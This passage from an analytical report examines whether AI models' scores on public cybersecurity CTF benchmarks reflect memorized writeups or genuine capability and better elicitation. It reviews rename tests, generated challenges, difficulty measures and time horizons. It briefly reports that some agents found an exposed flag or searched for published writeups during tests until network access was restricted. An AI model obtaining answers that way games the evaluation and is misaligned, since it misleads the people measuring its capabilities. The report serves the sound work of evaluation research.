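Benkraouda and colleagues renamed reverse-engineering challenges or paraphrased their descriptions by hand, leaving the code unchanged, then retested each model on the challenges it had solved before. On picoCTF tasks, no model lost more than 5 percentage points. On NYU CTF Bench, GPT-5 lost 30 points after renaming and 25 after paraphrasing, the coding model Codex lost 19 and 13, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost about 8 each time.

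The researchers interpret a drop in score as a sign that the model relied on the wording they changed. But they ran each version only once and did not rerun the original challenges. Because they kept only the challenges that a model had solved, every model started at 100% and could only go down. If GPT-5 solves each challenge in a group 70% of the time, retesting the ones it happened to solve would give an average drop of 30 points even if the challenges were unchanged. The samples were also small, and Codex's larger drop seems to amount to three challenges out of 16.

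The pattern across the two sets fits this explanation better than memorization. Models could recite some picoCTF flags but almost none from the NYU set, so we would expect a larger drop on picoCTF if memorization were the cause. The NYU challenges are harder, and models probably solve them less consistently from run to run. Honarvar and colleagues largely avoided the problem by running the original versions five times alongside the edited ones, with different models from those used to select the challenges.

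### Freshly generated challenges

A tester can also write a program that generates a new challenge every time. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a test suite from Meta, adopted random generation explicitly to avoid memorization. For one type of task, the generator makes up a secret string, lists conditions that the string satisfies, and writes a program that checks them. The model sees only the program and has to find an input that passes. Every task has at least one solution because the secret string meets the conditions.

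Generated tasks can show an elicitation gain with little risk that remembered solutions contributed to it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, used the Meta tests about two months after their release. The original prompt made the model answer without showing any reasoning. Their agent, Naptime, let the model reason, run Python, use a debugger and check its answer. The table gives average scores on the buffer-overflow tasks, in which the model must write past the end of a block of memory to change a nearby value.

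| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

With the number of attempts held at 20, the better setup raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.20 to a perfect score. The weakest model hardly improved, partly because the prompt didn't include an instruction to look for a vulnerability. The tasks are simple and the original prompt was unusually restrictive, so the size of the gain may not carry over to full CTF challenges. The result is still good evidence that better elicitation can raise a score substantially even when the model can't draw on published solutions.

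Generators can introduce shortcuts. In another group of the Meta tests, many of the generated programs shared a function that crashed on any character other than a digit or one of a few letters. The model only had to cause a crash, so it could succeed without finding the intended flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed the faulty check, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Someone comparing only the scores might have wrongly concluded that the model had relied on memorized answers.

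*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) describes a generator for puzzles closer to ordinary CTF challenges. The generator picks one of 50 types of cryptographic puzzle, chooses random keys and a random flag, and has a language model write a short story around the result. On 50 test challenges with eight attempts each, o3 solved 32% without tools and 92% when it could run Python.

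Besides adding Python, the researchers doubled the token limit from 4,096 to 8,192. They report that the lower limit had cut off o3's reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each change, but both are forms of elicitation, and o3 could not have recalled flags that the generator had just made up.

A new flag does not mean that a challenge requires a new method. Muzsai and colleagues also trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on easy puzzles from the same generator. Its score with eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%, apparently on the easy part of the test set, since before training it had solved only 10% of all 50 challenges. The training data did not include the test flags, but the training puzzles were built from the same templates as the test puzzles. The model also improved on picoCTF tasks, which did not come from the generator, so at least some of what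 it learned applied beyond the templates.

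## Analyses by task difficulty

Researchers can look for indirect evidence that an agent remembers a method by examining which challenges it solves and how many tokens it spends on them. Rewriting a challenge can't reveal whether the agent remembers the method. Better elicitation and memorized solutions should add different kinds of solves, but a more capable model can produce either kind.

### What each cause predicts

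A larger budget or a better scaffold mostly lets an agent finish work that it would otherwise have abandoned, so the additional solves should be harder than the earlier ones and take more tokens. An agent that has memorized a solution can skip the work, so it should solve challenges using few tokens, including some that took human experts hours. Its success should depend more on whether a good writeup exists than on how hard people found the challenge.

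| Cause | Which challenges it adds | Tokens per solve |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Harder ones | High |
| Memorization | Well-documented ones, including some hard ones | Low |
| A more capable model | Harder ones | Lower than before on the same challenge |

A better model solves harder challenges, which better elicitation would also make possible, and uses fewer resources on challenges that older models could already solve, as would happen with memorization. It may also have learned more about common attacks, which have the most writeups.

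How well a challenge is documented is also confounded with its difficulty. More teams solve the easy challenges in a competition, so more people can write them up, and people have had longer to write up older challenges. If the older challenges in a test set are also easier, an agent that had never seen a writeup would still do best on the well-documented ones.

A test set in which every challenge has a writeup avoids this problem but leaves no undocumented group for comparison. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercially available models on ten such challenges and gave partial credit for intermediate steps. The best model completed 35% of the steps on average. Average completion across all ten models ranged from 10% on the hardest challenge to 25% on the easiest, so a public writeup is not enough for success.

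The agents did better on challenges that followed a common pattern, in which the attacker breaks into a website and then gains administrator rights, than on those that required unusual discoveries. This could reflect general skill or familiarity with published solutions, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues say they cannot rule out leakage into the training data.

### Measuring difficulty

To separate the effect of documentation from that of difficulty, researchers need to compare equally hard challenges. They can measure difficulty in several ways, but none is ideal.

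**First-solve time** comes from real competitions, but it records the fastest team, which may be much quicker than a typical expert. It also probably falls as more teams attempt the same challenge, and Zhang and colleagues list 4,493 teams for the HackTheBox competition but just over 500 for HKCert. Teams may also work on several challenges at once or leave one until late in the event, so the recorded time can exceed the time spent on the challenge.

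Point values are easy to obtain, but organizers often set them before anyone has attempted the challenge. They also mean different things in different competitions. The Cell challenge has the highest difficulty rating in NYU CTF Bench, yet it is comparable to a professional challenge that the fastest team solved in 45 minutes.

**Expert times** are closer to what researchers want to know. AISI reports that it has timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed attempts for its six longest tasks, which matter most in a search for solves that used suspiciously little compute. AISI also sorts its tasks into four tiers by the skill they require, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". This doesn't require timing anyone, but the tiers are too coarse to show whether a solve used a tenth of the expected compute.

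**Model solve rates** are the cheapest measure, because researchers can calculate them from existing results. Shao and colleagues used them to choose the 50 NYU challenges on which they tested temperature and other sampling settings. They counted how many of 12 earlier agent configurations had solved each challenge:

| Band | Earlier configurations that solved it |
|---|---|
| Hard | 0–3 |
| Moderate | 4–6 |
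| Easy | 6–9 |
| Very easy | 9–12 |

The difficulty bands overlap, so a challenge that six or nine configurations solved could belong to either of two bands. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved all the very easy challenges, but Claude 4 Sonnet solved a little over 40% of the hard ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 25%. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 each solved fewer than half of the moderate challenges and under 10% of the hard ones.

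Using this decline as evidence that success follows difficulty is circular, because the difficulty ratings depend on how many models solve each challenge. Suppose most models have memorized the solution to a challenge that took human teams ten hours. Most of them solve it, so it is rated very easy, and a researcher looking for unexpected solves of hard challenges would miss it.

Memorized solutions can make tasks look easier than they are when difficulty is estimated from model solve rates. Leaving out the model under study doesn't solve this problem if the other models trained on the same writeups. Solve rates are a much safer measure of difficulty on private tasks, where the models are unlikely to share any memorized solutions.

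### The 11-minute limit on Cybench

In the best-known result on difficulty, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that no model could solve a Cybench challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes without guidance. Most attempts at challenges with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less succeeded.

Giving two models three attempts, a more flexible terminal or a web search tool did not raise the difficulty limit for either one. Guidance in the form of subtasks did raise it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the more flexible terminal solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team just over two hours.

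This pattern is evidence against widespread memorization of complete solutions in 2024. Cybench's hard challenges were also well documented, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's knowledge cutoff was late enough that it could have seen many of the solutions. Yet it solved no challenges above the 11-minute difficulty level, the same limit as several other models.

The limit may also be partly due to elicitation. An agent restricted to 15 rounds and a memory of three exchanges might fail a long challenge even if it had memorized the right approach.

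Newer models solve tasks far beyond the 11-minute limit. Irregular describes Cybench scores as relatively flat through late 2024, with most models below 25%, before a sharp rise in the second half of 2025. The chart it uses shows some older models' scores adjusted downward for contamination, which makes the later rise look steeper if the newer scores were not adjusted the same way.

To average 93%, Claude Opus 4.6 must have solved many challenges that took human teams hours. Greater capability, longer runs and memorized solutions could all have helped it past the old limit. First-solve times alone aren't enough to tell which of these contributed.

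### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Private tasks show what model improvement looks like when memorization is unlikely. McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress of ten models on AISI's 71 CTF tasks into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model unlocks, meaning that it solves them in at least two of five runs.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task it has unlocked.
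- **Reliability** is the share of runs in which it solves an unlocked task.

They estimated a regression for each part. For reach, it was:

u = α + β_gen × g + β_pass × π + β_int × (g × π) + error

Here u is 1 if the model unlocks the task and 0 otherwise. The variable g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. The difficulty measure, π, is the median solve rate of the other models, so a higher value means an easier task. Both g and π have their averages subtracted.

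β_gen is the change between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. The interaction, β_int, measures how that change varies with difficulty. For a task whose solve rate differs from the average by d, the change is β_gen + β_int × d. In the table, a "harder" task has a solve rate 30 percentage points below average and an "easier" one 30 points above.

| Part | β_gen | β_int | Average task | Harder task | Easier task |
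|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | −0.760 | +49 points | +72 points | +26 points |
| Reliability | +0.218 | −0.977 | +22 points | +51 points | −8 points |
| Efficiency | −0.599 | +0.766 | 25% of the tokens | 15% of the tokens | 43% of the tokens |

We calculated the last three columns from the published coefficients. Efficiency uses the base-10 logarithm of tokens, so −0.599 means the newest model needs about a quarter (10^−0.599) as many tokens as the oldest model for the same task.

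In their appendix, McFadyen and colleagues interpret a positive value of the efficiency interaction as larger savings on easier tasks, but their equation implies larger savings on harder ones. They found this interaction unstable on other benchmarks and don't base their conclusions on it.

Much of the concentration of gains on harder tasks is a ceiling effect. All ten models unlocked the same 27 of the 71 tasks, so newer models could not unlock any more of those. Harder tasks left more room for improvement. They also tend to require longer runs, and newer models make better use of longer runs. Newer models did become more efficient on the 27 shared tasks, where the newest model needed about 40% of the oldest model's tokens.

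These results make it harder to detect memorization on public challenges. In about a year, with a similar setup and largely private tasks, models began to solve much harder tasks and cut the cost of an average task by about three quarters. Ordinary improvement could therefore let a new model solve a public challenge with roughly a quarter of its predecessor's tokens, even without memorization.

Progress is also uneven across tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a surprising result on one task means little.

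### Tokens against human time

A different approach is to ask how many tokens a task should take, given how long it takes a person. AISI found the cheapest successful run by any of 11 models on each of 78 CTF tasks and compared its token count with the human time. It did the same for 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. Both sets roughly followed a power law:

tokens = A × (human time)^b

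The exponent b was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI also gives rough totals of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. Tokens therefore rise roughly 1,000-fold while task length rises 60-fold. This is steeper than the exponent allows, so the totals are too imprecise to use as a standard for individual challenges.

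A tester could fit the line to private tasks and then look for public challenges solved with far fewer tokens than it predicts. Suppose a one-hour private task needs at least 1 million tokens. A ten-hour task should then need between 5 and 10 million. If an agent solves a ten-hour public challenge with 100,000 tokens, it has used 50 to 100 times fewer than expected. Even if its model is four times as efficient as the models used to fit the line, that is still at least 12 times fewer than expected.

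Such a solve would be a good candidate for recall, but there are other explanations:

- The agent may have found the flag or a writeup during the test, as six models did with the exposed flag for Robust CBC, Cybench's hardest challenge.
- The human time may be wrong, for instance because no team tried the challenge until late in the competition.
- The challenge may have taken people a long time to read or search through, while a model could do the same work in a few steps.
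- The model may have recognized a standard attack without having seen this particular challenge.
- The solve may have been lucky. AISI found wide variation around the line, and a tester who checks 40 challenges with ten models will probably find some extreme cases.

A flagged result is therefore a reason to investigate further. A tester could read the transcript, ask the model for the answer without tools, and run a version of the task with a new flag and different code. Together, these checks could rule out leaks and memorized flags, though none would always show whether the model had remembered a method.

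The test also misses many kinds of memorization. Dynastic takes only a few steps to solve without a memorized solution, so having one would save almost no work. A model that has memorized a solution imperfectly may use millions of tokens correcting it and end up near the line.

First-solve times create another problem, because they come from the fastest of hundreds of teams, while AISI's line is based on how long a skilled person takes. If the fastest team solved a challenge in one hour but a typical expert would need ten, a prediction based on the one-hour time would be too low, and a model that used few tokens because it had memorized the solution might look normal. The tester would first have to convert both kinds of human time to the same scale.

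### Time horizons and their budgets

Researchers often combine success rates and human times into a single number, the time horizon. This is the human task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applies a method that METR developed for software tasks. The researcher fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

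P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − ln T)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, θ is the model's ability, and a is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which ln T equals θ. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/a), so with a = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A horizon depends heavily on the token budget, because a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best recent models, AISI estimates an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. Two reports on the same model could therefore appear to show a year of progress if they used different budgets.

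The larger budget also makes the recent trend about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain. The longest task that AISI describes in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier found that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate horizons. The later estimate uses a different statistical fit, but it still depends on extending the curve beyond the lengths of the tasks.

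### Horizons on public tasks

Exposure to published solutions could raise a time horizon measured on public tasks, particularly if a model has memorized the solutions to a few very long ones. It could also exaggerate the trend, because newer models have later knowledge cutoffs.

Peters measured horizons on 552 public or newly written tasks, including all of InterCode-CTF and Cybench and 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The rest were short command-line exercises. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF challenges. The best models in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months.

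Peters says many of the tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data. Several models also searched for writeups during the tests until Peters restricted their network access.

A larger study by the company Lyptus Research involved ten professional security experts. According to a summary of the newsletter *Import AI 452*, it uses many of the same public tests and a new dataset of 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons in this study have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

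| Study | Models | Success rate | Budget | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, public tasks | Best of mid-2025 | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF challenges | 6 minutes |
| AISI, largely private tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | Best of early 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | Best of early 2026 | 50% | 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours |
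| AISI, largely private tasks | Best of 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours |
| AISI, largely private tasks | Best of 2026 | 80% | 50 million tokens | About 14 hours |

The six-minute horizon on public tasks is shorter than Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes on AISI's tasks, even though AISI required a higher success rate. Exposure alone would have made the horizon on public tasks longer. But Sonnet 4.5 was a newer model with a larger budget, and the human times differ too. Peters estimated most CTF times with AI assistance, using Cybench's first-solve times as a reference, which probably made the tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

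The effect of the token budget is a little easier to compare. In the Lyptus study, five times as many tokens made the horizon 3.4 times as long, or about 1.7 times as long for each doubling of the budget. AISI's figures give about 1.6 times for each doubling. If exposure greatly increased the benefit of larger budgets, the study with more public tasks should show a much larger effect. The similar results are only mild evidence against this, because the models, budgets and tasks differ and the benefit may shrink at larger budgets.

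*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) described plans for three to five runs per task, time estimates from paid experts, and tests with stronger scaffolds. These changes would make the horizon estimates more accurate, but measuring exposure would also require knowing which solutions each model could have seen.

### A regression that includes writeups

Researchers could estimate all these effects together, using many models, challenges and budgets. One possible regression is:

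ln(−ln(1 − P)) = α_m + b₁D + b₂B + b₃W + b₄(D × B) + b₅(D × W) + b₆(B × W) + b₇(D × R)

P is the chance that a model solves a challenge in one run. α_m is a separate constant for each model that captures its general capability. D is the logarithm of human time, B is the logarithm of the token budget, and R is the model's release date. W measures the writeups published before the model's knowledge cutoff, for example as ln(1 + number of writeups).

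The interactions correspond to the predictions at the start of the section. A positive b₄ would mean that larger budgets help most on hard challenges. A positive b₅ would mean that writeups help most on hard challenges, as low-budget solves of hard but well-documented challenges would suggest. A positive b₆ would mean that exposure makes a larger budget more effective. Of the three, b₆ bears most directly on whether memorization inflates elicitation gains. The size and even the sign of each interaction may depend on the scale.

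The last term, b₇, allows for the possibility that newer models improve more on hard challenges even without exposure to writeups, as they did on AISI's private tasks. Without this term, the estimated effect of writeups could include that improvement, because newer models also have later cutoffs.

Writeups still tend to cover older and easier challenges, so researchers could replace b₁D with a separate constant for each challenge. On each challenge, the regression would then compare models whose cutoffs came before its writeups appeared with models whose cutoffs came after. This is a form of difference-in-differences, and it removes any fixed difference in difficulty between well-documented and poorly documented challenges. A second regression, with the logarithm of tokens per solve as the outcome, could test whether writeups let models solve challenges with fewer tokens.

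The data would be hard to collect. Search engines miss private and deleted writeups, developers often give only approximate training cutoffs, and one excellent writeup may matter more than ten poor ones. Nearly all the well-known public challenges are older than recent models, so researchers would need older models or a steady supply of new challenges. Peters found that developers had already withdrawn public access to several older models that would have been useful.

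Nobody appears to have published this regression for CTF challenges. McFadyen and colleagues come closest. Their analysis has terms for model generation, difficulty and their interaction, but none for writeups, which would have almost no measurable effect because the tasks are largely private. The Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues record success and cost for several models on 39 public challenges. Researchers could add first-solve times and dated writeup counts to those results, but they would also need models with earlier cutoffs to estimate the effect of exposure.
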